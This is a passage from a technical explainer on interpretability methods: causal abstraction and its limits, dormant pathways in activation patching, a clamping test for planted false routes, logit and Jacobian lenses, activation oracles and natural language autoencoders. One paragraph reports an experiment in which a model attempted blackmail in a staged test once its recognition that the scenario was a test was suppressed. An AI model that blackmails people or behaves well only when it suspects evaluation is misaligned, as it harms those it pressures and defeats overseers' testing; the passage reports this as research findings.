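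A network that cannot do the task violates the theorem's last assumption, so these results go beyond what Sutter and colleagues proved. They are possible because IIA counts only runs with a swap, and the map can make those runs produce the right answer even if the network gets ordinary inputs wrong.

Some alignments did fail. One algorithm for hierarchical equality copies the first item, a, into a variable and does everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. A non-linear map trained on 1,000 swaps could fit over 99 percent of them, but with the full 1,280,000 it never got above 55 percent, even on the training data. This is probably because the map was too small to represent the function in the proof.

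Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in other ways, but a perfect score is almost uninformative if they allow any map. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

### Keeping the map linear

The simplest response is to keep the restriction. In the example with the idle unit, no rotation gives the right answers. In some pairs, the base and the source both have the answer "false" but differ in *left*. The swap must change the answer to "true" whether *left* goes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. A linear swap of one direction moves the answer unit by opposite amounts in these two cases, so the swap can raise that unit in only one of them.

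Linear maps were also more informative on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Their IIA roughly tracked the model's accuracy during training, while the largest non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout.

This reply assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store variables in linear subspaces of activation space, such as lines or planes. Researchers have found linear structure for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and much else, but most of them looked only for linear structure, so we can't infer from their successes how much they missed. Csordás and colleagues found a clear exception in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, where a vector's direction gave the identity of a symbol and the vector's length gave the symbol's position. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language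 model. Curved arrangements are not necessarily exceptions. For example, language models represent the days of the week around a circle, but a circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate with $k = 2$.

Using a linear map does not guarantee a valid test either. In some of Sutter and colleagues' tests, the linear map's IIA was higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps link causally unrelated features, and that rotations fail on tasks that need a more expressive map.

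### Weighing accuracy against complexity

A researcher can train several kinds of map and report how complex a map has to be to reach a given IIA. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the largest non-linear map, with eight layers, aligned the algorithm at every stage of the model's training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training. The complexity needed for a good fit therefore fell as the model learned the task, which the eight-layer map's score alone would not have shown.

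It is hard to decide how much added complexity in the map a gain in accuracy justifies. If a linear map reaches 85 percent accuracy and a two-layer map reaches 99 percent, the extra 14 points could come from a variable the network stores non-linearly or from computation the map does itself. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide, and the earlier debate about probes did not produce one.

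As with probes, an untrained copy of the network is a useful baseline. Suppose the linear map scores 85 percent on the trained network and 55 on the copy, while the two-layer map scores 99 and 97. Training then accounts for 30 points of the linear map's score but only 2 of the two-layer map's, so the linear result is better evidence despite being lower. This comparison assumes that whatever a map can do on the untrained network, it also does on the trained one, which is not certain.

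### Testing the map on new inputs

The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, since it needs an entry for every combination of inputs. A natural way to test a learned map for overfitting is to check whether it still works on inputs unlike its training data.

The Pythia maps had passed an ordinary version of this test, in which the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map no longer aligned the algorithm with the untrained model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still had a perfect IIA, and the linear map had a reasonably high one. Unlike holding out sentences alone, holding out names therefore distinguished the model that had learned the task from the one that had not.

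This reply seems to me the most useful because it doesn't require a view about how networks store information. As with probes, though, the researcher has to hold out the right thing, which could be the names, the verbs or the sentence template. The evidence is still limited, since this experiment covered one task and one layer of one model.

### Accepting the theorem

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the result but deny that it defeats causal abstraction. They compare it to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. They distinguish the question of whether a network implements an algorithm from the question of whether saying so explains anything.

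On their account, a network implements an algorithm if some admissible map makes the two match under interventions, and they are inclined to admit any map. Even a contrived map lets someone set *left* without disturbing *right* and get the output that the algorithm gives. If the aim is only to control one fixed network on one fixed set of inputs, it is hard to see what more a causal explanation could offer.

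Researchers usually also want to predict what a system will do on inputs they haven't tried, or after further training. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing the two relations, we can predict that the child will also solve it with arrows, once the child can tell "up" from "down". A good algorithmic explanation of a network should support the same kind of prediction. This requires the network's own processing to set the variables correctly on new inputs, and if the map amounts to a lookup table, we have no reason to expect that it will.

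This defence keeps a precise definition of implementation without assuming linearity, but it makes "the network implements this algorithm" a very weak claim, true of nearly every network that solves the task. The important evidence is then how well the algorithm predicts behaviour on new inputs, so in practice the defence depends on tests like the one with held-out names.

A researcher can't rely on the difficulty of training to rule out a map that performs the computation itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard also argue that such contrived maps are strikingly hard to find, noting that Sutter and colleagues could not learn them even with multi-layer reversible networks. That holds for the algorithm that copies the first item, but the same kind of network learned a perfect map for the untrained Pythia models from a million swaps, repeated twice.

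## Checking that an intervention worked by the model's own route

An alignment can pass a test on new inputs and still be misleading about how the model normally computes its output. Swapping one part of an activation and keeping the rest often creates a combination that no ordinary input produces. Later layers may turn this combination into the predicted answer through units that never affect the output on ordinary inputs. In that case, the intervention's success is not evidence that the model normally uses the state that the researcher changed.

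### A dormant pathway in three units

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that copies a number. The input $x$ sets three hidden units to $h = (x, 0, x)$, and the output is $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, which always equals $x$. The network copies $x$ through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second unit is connected to the output with a weight of 2 but is dormant, meaning that its value is 0 for every input.

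Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching the first or the second unit alone changes nothing. But we can also patch along the direction halfway between them, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)$$

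The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch gives the predicted answer for every pair of inputs, so its IIA is 100 percent. But the third unit still holds 1, and the other 4 comes from the second unit, which no input ever activates. The patch picks up the difference between the two inputs from the first unit and changes the output through the second.

Transformers have many directions that could form such pairs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP maps 3,072 hidden units to 768 numbers, which it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation therefore have no effect on the MLP's output. If one of these dimensions varies with the property under test, a search for a useful direction can combine it with a dormant direction.

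### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in the John and Mary task, where GPT-2 small uses the order of the two names to pick the right one. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction that carries the order, once among the hidden units of the layer-8 MLP and once in the residual stream after that layer. A successful patch makes the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name, where 100 percent brings it to zero on average:

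| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same, without the part that has no effect downstream | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole activation slightly helps the model get the right name. Neither happens in the residual stream. Every direction there matters to some later component, so the team instead removed the part that the name movers cannot read. The residual stream is also safer to intervene on because everything that earlier layers contribute at that position passes through it.

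Makelov and colleagues find it implausible, as a general explanation, that the MLP holds two copies of the name order whose effects normally cancel, and that patching one copy reveals this real structure. The same would have to be true of nearly every MLP between two communicating components. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, which is hard to explain by anything the MLP had learned.

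### How common are such cases?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this geometry will be common, but deny that it is an illusion. Ordinary inputs also vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction the model uses will usually overlap with those directions. A check that removes the overlap can then reject a direction the model uses. In the three-unit network, the part of the third unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that part alone moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20 percent of the full effect.

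This result depends on whether we rescale the remaining part, which is shorter than the original direction. If we rescale it to length 1, as in the patches on GPT-2, the full effect returns. (Rescaling therefore narrows the gap, although Wu and colleagues expect it to widen the gap.) The false direction behaves the same way, keeping 40 percent of its effect without rescaling and 100 percent with it. The check therefore can't separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling, because the output reads only one direction. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output weights read 768 directions.

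The other objection is that the evidence from real models is weak. The MLP direction made GPT-2 give the wrong name in only 4.2 percent of cases, although the model normally gets 91.6 percent of the prompts right. A logit difference can also shrink by half while the probabilities barely change, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In a second experiment, on facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location, the team trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, so each direction could have learned just to return the other answer.

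On accuracy, Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the answer in this task, so one that consistently shifts the logit difference by half matters even if it can't change the answer alone. They had also tested the name-order directions on new names and sentence templates. Still, anyone who required a high IIA would have rejected the MLP direction and kept the one in the residual stream, which reached 74.8 percent. Neither paper shows how often a direction with a high IIA works through a dormant pathway.

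### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Combining values from two ordinary states can produce a state that doesn't ordinarily occur. Suppose the ordinary values of two units fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it, 1.41 from the centre. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that the only convex shape that never produces such outside points is a box with sides parallel to the units' axes.

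Researchers measured how far interventions shift activations from their natural distribution in Llama-family language models. They tested three methods: adding the difference between two class averages, distributed alignment search (DAS), and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates an activation as a combination of a few learned directions, and researchers replace the original activation with this approximation. With all three methods, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than two samples of natural activations differed from each other. This shift does not by itself invalidate the methods.

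Some of this divergence is harmless, since a change that later layers ignore can't affect the answer. Other divergence is pernicious because it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave silent. Grant and colleagues give an example in which a network chooses class A if the sum of three units is positive, and each class has two kinds of input. Adding the average difference between the classes to the B inputs has these results:

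| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, after the patch | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, after the patch | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches turn B into A, so both would count equally toward a success rate. But the first works only through unit 3, which no ordinary input activates. This undermines the claim that class A inputs normally produce the answer this way, though not the claim that adding this vector can change the answer.

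A patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, a signal from the context can trigger a third answer, C. On ordinary inputs, the signal never triggers C when it is below 1, but after the first patch it does so whenever it is above 0.75. An experiment that includes only contexts with signals of 0.75 or lower would miss this effect.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS objective that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this term a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, training with a modified version of the term alone cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the alignments transferred better to new classes. However, the term reduces both harmless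 and harmful divergence. The paper acknowledges that a hidden pathway may still be active when the distance is smaller, and that there is still no general method for identifying harmful divergence.

### Planting a false route

To evaluate such a method, researchers need interventions whose route they know. Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, preprint, September 2026) create such interventions by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They use two tasks. One is subject–verb agreement, with prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, which they call the gender task, the model has to produce "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that".

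Each planted unit computes

$$a = \text{ReLU}(u \cdot z - b)$$

where $z$ is the input to a later layer's MLP and $u$ is a chosen direction. The threshold $b$ lies slightly above the highest value of $u \cdot z$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of them and the model's answers stay the same, but an intervention that pushes $z$ too far along $u$ turns the unit on. Rerunning the intervention with the planted units switched off shows whether it needed them. If a successful intervention then no longer gives the predicted answer, it is a wrong-mechanism success.

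The pathways come in four kinds. The first uses new units, the second adds to a single existing unit, and the third spreads its effect over 64 existing units. These three are "unit-visible" because they can push individual units outside their natural range. The fourth spreads its effect over 128 units and keeps each within its natural range, so only their combination is unusual. The study covers 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions.

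### Distance from ordinary activations

Measuring how far an altered activation lay from its nearest neighbour among ordinary ones was a poor way to detect wrong-mechanism successes. The AUROC, which would be high if these successes lay further away than genuine ones, never exceeded 0.62. On the gender task it ranged from 0.21 to 0.46, so wrong-mechanism successes there tended to be closer to ordinary activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change alter the decision, while a genuine success often requires a larger one.

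The *reward-lens* software already uses a check of this kind. It flags a patch by its Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much ordinary activations vary in each direction, and labels the patch pernicious if its effect is also large. In the benchmark, the AUROC of that distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. Adding effect size is unlikely to solve the problem, because genuine successes also have large effects.

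Grant and colleagues had suggested another test, which isolates the unnatural part of the altered activation, adds it to ordinary activations, and checks whether the output changes. The test did better than nearest-neighbour distance on many unit-visible pathways, but it was inconsistent.

### The clamping test

Liu and Chen's own test looks at later layers instead of the place where the researcher intervened. They call its score the Hidden-Pathway Contribution. For a choice between "are" and "is", the steps are:

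1. Run ordinary prompts and group them by the model's answer.
2. For each group, record the range of every MLP unit in the later layers at the final position, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 percent at each end.
3. Run the intervention and record the logit difference $D$ and the answer it favours.
4. Repeat the intervention, but force every later MLP unit into the range it has in ordinary runs with that answer. Go layer by layer, so that each layer receives the results of the earlier clamping.
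5. Record the new logit difference and compute

$$\text{score} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(D)\,(D - D_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median of } |D| \text{ on ordinary prompts}}$$

Suppose a model prefers "is", a patch makes it favour "are" by a difference of +2, and the median difference on ordinary prompts is 2.5. The score is the drop in the difference when units are clamped to their usual range, divided by that median. If clamping lowers the difference to −1, the score is (2 + 1)/2.5 = 1.2, so the patch depended on units outside their usual range. If clamping lowers it only to +1.9, the score is 0.04, so the patch hardly depended on them. The test doesn't require labels for the interventions, and divergence that has no effect on later layers doesn't raise the score.

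A variant first projects each layer's activation onto the space spanned by the variation among its 30 nearest natural neighbours, and then clamps it. This can also remove unusual combinations of units. The table gives the range of average AUROCs across the four models and two tasks, for successful interventions only:

| Test | Unit-visible pathways | Pathways within natural ranges |
|---|---|---|
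| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Grant and colleagues' test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projection, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores for unit-visible pathways partly follow from how the study defines the correct label. Clamping a planted unit that is silent on every ordinary prompt amounts to switching it off, and the definition is nearly the same. Pathways within natural ranges are the harder test. On these, clamping alone scored 0.94 on the agreement task in GPT-2, but at most 0.70 on either task in the three larger models. Projection raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, but it scored 0.48 on Qwen's gender task, no better than guessing.

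The individual figures are also less stable than they appear in the table. They are averages over separate configurations. Pooling GPT-2's interventions on the gender task instead lowers the clamping scores for unit-visible pathways from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and the clamping AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

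### What alignment search finds

DAS is especially prone to working by a route other than the model's own, because it searches for any direction that changes the output. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted unit-visible pathways. On the gender task, the planted units supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes. On the agreement task, where the natural signal is strong, that share of successes was at most 7 percent in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 percent in Qwen.

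They also barred DAS from the 32 directions in which ordinary activations vary most and from the direction it had found in the unmodified model. On GPT-2's gender task, DAS still succeeded in 12 to 26 percent of cases with unit-visible pathways, always mainly through the planted units. A researcher who saw only the success rate might have concluded that the remaining directions normally carry gender.

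These rates show what can happen when an easy false route exists. The team set the strength of the planted units so that a modest overshoot would shift the logit difference by about 3. Nothing suggests that training often produces such easy routes.

A training penalty helped in GPT-2 by discouraging directions that push later MLP activations away from those that normally accompany the intended answer. On the gender task with unit-visible pathways, it cut the share of successes that depended mainly on planted units from at least 98.5 percent to under 5 percent, but the success rate also fell, from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. The penalty did not fix the restricted search, where at least 92 percent of the remaining successes still depended mainly on planted units.

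### Models with nothing planted

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the unmodified models, counting an intervention as suspicious if its score was above 1. For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8 percent of successes were suspicious in any model and task. In Pythia-6.9B, they also ran a search that excluded the main direction of variation and the direction DAS had already found. Its interventions succeeded on 24 to 33 percent of examples, but none of the 2,232 successes was suspicious, so the genuine signal probably extends into the remaining directions.

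Qwen was the exception. Under the same restriction, 49 of its 154 successes for agreement and 10 of its 71 for gender had scores above 1, all after interventions at the final token. Full patches at that token produced no such cases. These successes may have worked by a false route, but the scores can't confirm it, because clamping can make later layers compensate and so distort the score.

The team tested what the low rates can rule out by applying the same threshold to the models with planted pathways. The threshold detected 80 to 94 percent of the wrong-mechanism successes whose pathways pushed single MLP units outside their natural ranges, but at most 2.6 percent of those whose pathways kept units within them. The low rates are therefore good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks rarely depend on single MLP units leaving their range. They provide almost no evidence about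 unusual combinations of values within those ranges, and the test doesn't cover attention or earlier positions.

All these interventions were also in the residual stream, while Makelov and colleagues found their dormant pathway inside an MLP. The two results are compatible, and both are reasons to prefer intervening in the residual stream.

### A procedure to follow now

1. Decide whether the claim is about control or about the model's normal computation. If it is only that changing a state can change the answer, a false route does not undermine it.
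2. Intervene in the residual stream if possible, and keep the change within the natural gap between the two classes.
3. Patch the whole activation at the same place. If a learned direction works and the whole activation doesn't, suspect a dormant pathway. For a direction inside an MLP, also remove the part that the output weights ignore, rescale the rest and repeat the patch.
4. Run the clamping test with and without projection. Estimate the natural ranges on prompts that you do not intervene on, which is stricter than Liu and Chen's version, and clamp every later layer.
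5. Plant both unit-visible and within-range pathways in a copy of your model, and report what share of the wrong-mechanism successes the test catches.
6. Repeat the intervention in other contexts, as Grant and colleagues advise, because some side effects appear only there.
7. Limit the conclusion to what the test could have detected. If it misses nearly all the planted pathways that stay within natural ranges, a low score supports "this patch does not depend on single MLP units leaving their usual range", but not "this patch works by the model's normal mechanism".

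## Turning an internal state into words

Every test so far starts from a property the researcher chose in advance, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. When a model does something unexpected, there may be no obvious property to choose. Several methods instead turn an activation into something a person can read, such as a ranked list of words or a paragraph of text, and others answer open-ended questions about it. These methods usually produce a hypothesis, which the researcher can then test with probes and interventions.

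### The logit lens and sparse autoencoders

A language model computes its logits by rescaling the last layer's activation and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same with an activation from an earlier layer:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Applying the model's output matrix to an internal state gives a ranked list of tokens and takes no training. Suppose that at "cabinet" in layer 20, the list ranks "are" above "is" after "The keys near the cabinet", and "is" above "are" after "The key near the cabinet". Information about whether the subject is singular or plural has then reached that position in a form that the output matrix can decode.

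The logit lens assumes that earlier layers use the same directions as the last one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that the lens works well in a model's last several layers but less well in earlier ones. The tuned lens corrects the mismatch with a trained linear map for each layer. But the map is trained to predict the model's final output, so it tends to show the final answer early and miss the intermediate steps.

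Sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation with a few learned directions, don't depend on the vocabulary. Each direction $d_i$ gets a strength $f_i$ of zero or more, and in the standard version, training minimises

$$\Big\|h - b - \sum_i f_i d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where $b$ is a learned constant. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. Nobody has to name a property beforehand, but the directions come without labels. A person or a language model has to read the texts that activate each direction most strongly and guess what they have in common. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, add that the learned directions can have unpredictable gaps in what they cover.

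### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built the Jacobian lens to find what a model is poised to say, now or later. It measures how a small change to an activation would change the final layer. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers in the two activations. The lens averages it over 1,000 ordinary prompts, over every position $s$ where the change could occur, and over every position $u$ from there on:

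$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\ s,\ u \geq s}{\text{average}}\ \frac{\partial h_L(u)}{\partial h_\ell(s)}, \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Here $h_L(u)$ is the final layer's activation at position $u$. If $J_\ell$ leaves every activation unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

For example, suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, and the output matrix uses the second as the score for "are". A middle layer stores a plural subject as (2, 0), so the logit lens gives "are" a score of 0 (ignoring the rescaling). Later layers multiply the first number by 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the prompt, and add the result to the second. The Jacobian lens uses the average multiplier, 0.8, so it gives "are" a score of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

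The averaging is meant to separate a general disposition to say a word from effects specific to one prompt. If a direction raises the score of "are" by 1 in half the prompts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is 0, so it doesn't change the lens's score for "are". Including later positions also matters, because versions restricted to a single position do only slightly better than the logit lens, according to Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. His review appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited.

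At each layer, each token has its own direction, called a J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of activations that are non-negative combinations of a few of these vectors, usually at most 25. It never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the model's activations, after allowing for what random directions would explain.

The J-space is small, but it seems to matter for reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the readout at its middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped only the activation's "spider" and "ant" components, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

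The "spider" vector might already contain part of the answer "8", which would confound the result. But swapping the intermediate concept took effect at layers about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the concept came first. The team also built representations of the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations. Swapping only the J-space part of these representations, which accounts for about 10 to 15 percent of their variance, changed the answer in 61 percent of cases. Swapping the rest changed it in 28 percent of cases, and in 6 percent when the team also held the relevant J-space components fixed.

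### What happens when these states are removed

Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the test would affect intermediate reasoning more than the ability to output a word.

Sonnet 4.5 classified sentiment, judged whether a sentence was grammatical, answered multiple-choice questions and extracted answers from a passage about as well as before. It did much worse than the intact Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and two-step factual questions. Its performance on school maths problems dropped much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. The team thinks this is because writing down intermediate results reduces the need to hold them internally.

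The effect also depends on the layer. In one test, a passage implied a concept such as France without naming it, and the model was told either to name that concept or to name a different one. Removing the concept from early J-space layers barely affected the model's ability to name it, but made the model name it about five times as often when told to name a different one. Removing it from later layers made the model less likely to name it under either instruction.

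A model can use information that does not appear in the readout. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of fixed width, it breaks them in roughly the right place, so it must track their length. Yet no numbers appear in the J-space during this task, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties does not move the line breaks. If someone asks the model for the length of a line, the numbers do appear, and the same swap changes the answer. The absence of a property from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent or use it.

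The opposite error is to assume that the model is using whatever appears in the readout. "Spanish" appeared about equally often whether Sonnet 4.5 was naming a passage's language or continuing the passage. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model say that the passage was in French, but when continuing the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" while the model responded to a staged opportunity for blackmail. The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They conclude that recognising the test had helped prevent blackmail. Nanda expects some real effect but considers the experiment confounded, because removing these vectors also stops the model from writing the words, and that alone could change what it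 writes next.

Nanda's team reproduced several of the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, though the effects were often weaker. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or a less capable model. For two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so that experiment did not show a separate intermediate step. Nanda expects the lens to miss important states and produce many false positives, and he recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses.

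### Is the J-space a global workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory of conscious access in humans. On this theory, specialised processes in the brain run in parallel, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, call the finding a landmark but have several reservations:

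- **Ignition.** In the brain, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, and the first draft of the paper had not shown this for the J-space. The team then blended the input embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. Early layers followed the blend gradually, but from about 38 percent of the way through the network, activations switched sharply from one country to the other.
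- **Capacity.** About 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. Many of the vectors may describe the same idea, however, and in lists of unrelated words only one or two items were present at any single layer.
- **Anatomy.** The theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons, but the J-space shares its units with everything else the model represents.
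- **Recurrence.** Loops between brain regions sustain the human workspace without outside input. A transformer passes information through its layers once for each token.
- **Self.** The model has no body, and a conversation leaves no lasting memory in its weights.

These reservations concern the comparison with the brain more than the lens's value as a readout.

### Asking an untrained model

A list of single tokens can't show how the tokens relate to each other, and it can't include a concept that takes several tokens to name. Verbalizers avoid both problems by having a language model describe the activation in ordinary text.

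The simplest ones use a model as it is. Patchscopes, by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, and SelfIE, by Chen and colleagues, both insert an activation into a prompt that asks for an interpretation. For the usual example, the steps would be:

1. Run "The keys near the cabinet" and store the activation at "cabinet" from a middle layer.
2. Write a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "In other words, X means".
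3. Run the second prompt, but replace the activation at the placeholder with the stored one.
4. Let the model continue the text.

This is activation patching with a prompt that turns the effect into a description. Its weakness is that the model never learned to interpret activations in this position. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced a token's embedding with middle-layer activations, a copy of the model that hadn't been trained to interpret them produced nonsense. They consider supervised training substantially more effective.

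### Training on questions with known answers

To train a verbalizer this way, researchers need activations whose contents they know. LatentQA (Pan et al., 2024) gets them by controlling the prompt. In its dataset, the target model's prompt might include an instruction to act like a pirate. Another model, given that instruction, writes answers to questions about how the target will behave. The verbalizer then learns to give those answers from the target's activations alone.

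Activation oracles extend this to many kinds of questions. In Anthropic's description, the oracle usually starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains the question, the number of the layer the activations came from, and one placeholder for each activation. The oracle adds each activation to its own first-layer activation at the matching placeholder, then generates an answer.

The oracle is trained on three tasks. The first uses the LatentQA dataset. The second turns seven existing classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is positive in tone. In the third, the oracle receives an activation from some point in a text and predicts the words before or after it. This task needs no labels, so it can use almost any text. In Anthropic's tests, adding tasks improved performance, and oracles could answer questions about fine-tuned versions of the target model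 that were not used in their training.

An oracle is like a probe that a researcher can create by writing a question. Like a large probe, it may infer something that the target has not. For example, if the target's internal state contains several clues that a user is Irish but the target has not combined them, the oracle may draw that conclusion itself. An oracle also can't reveal something that nobody thinks to ask about, and the wording of the question can affect its answer.

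### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, needs neither questions nor known answers. Its training tests whether a second model can rebuild the activation from a description of it:

1. **Activation to text.** The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the embedding of a special token in that prompt. The verbalizer then generates a description $z$ of less than 500 tokens.
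2. **Text to activation.** The reconstructor is another copy of the target, cut off after the layer $\ell$ that the activation came from. It reads the description inside a second fixed prompt. A learned linear map plus a constant turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction $\hat{h}$.

The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\|h - AR(z)\|^2\right]$$

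$AV$ is the verbalizer, $AR$ is the reconstructor, and every activation $h$ is first rescaled to length 1. To make the loss easier to interpret, the team reports the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 0.8 for texts about law and −0.8 for texts about sport, and the second is 0.6 for plural subjects and −0.6 for singular ones. If all four combinations are equally common, the average is (0, 0), and every activation lies at a squared distance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 from it. Suppose the descriptions always state the topic but never whether the subject is singular or plural. The best reconstructions are then (0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0), which leave a squared error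 of 0.36, so the FVE is 1 − 0.36/1 = 0.64.

### The warm start and reinforcement learning

Because an untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, training begins with a warm start. The team cut ordinary texts off at random points, stored the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This typically gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

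The second stage drops the summaries and trains on the reconstruction error. The error doesn't provide an ordinary gradient for the verbalizer, because the text between the two models consists of sampled words. The verbalizer therefore learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward $-\|h - AR(z)\|^2$. In the version for open models, each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of activations, and sample several descriptions of each.
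2. Reconstruct the activation from every description and compute the rewards.
3. Make the verbalizer more likely to produce the descriptions that scored above the others for the same activation. If two descriptions leave errors of 0.5 and 0.3, the second becomes more likely.
4. Adjust the reconstructor by one gradient step to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

Each tenfold increase in the number of training steps raised the FVE by about the same amount. The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

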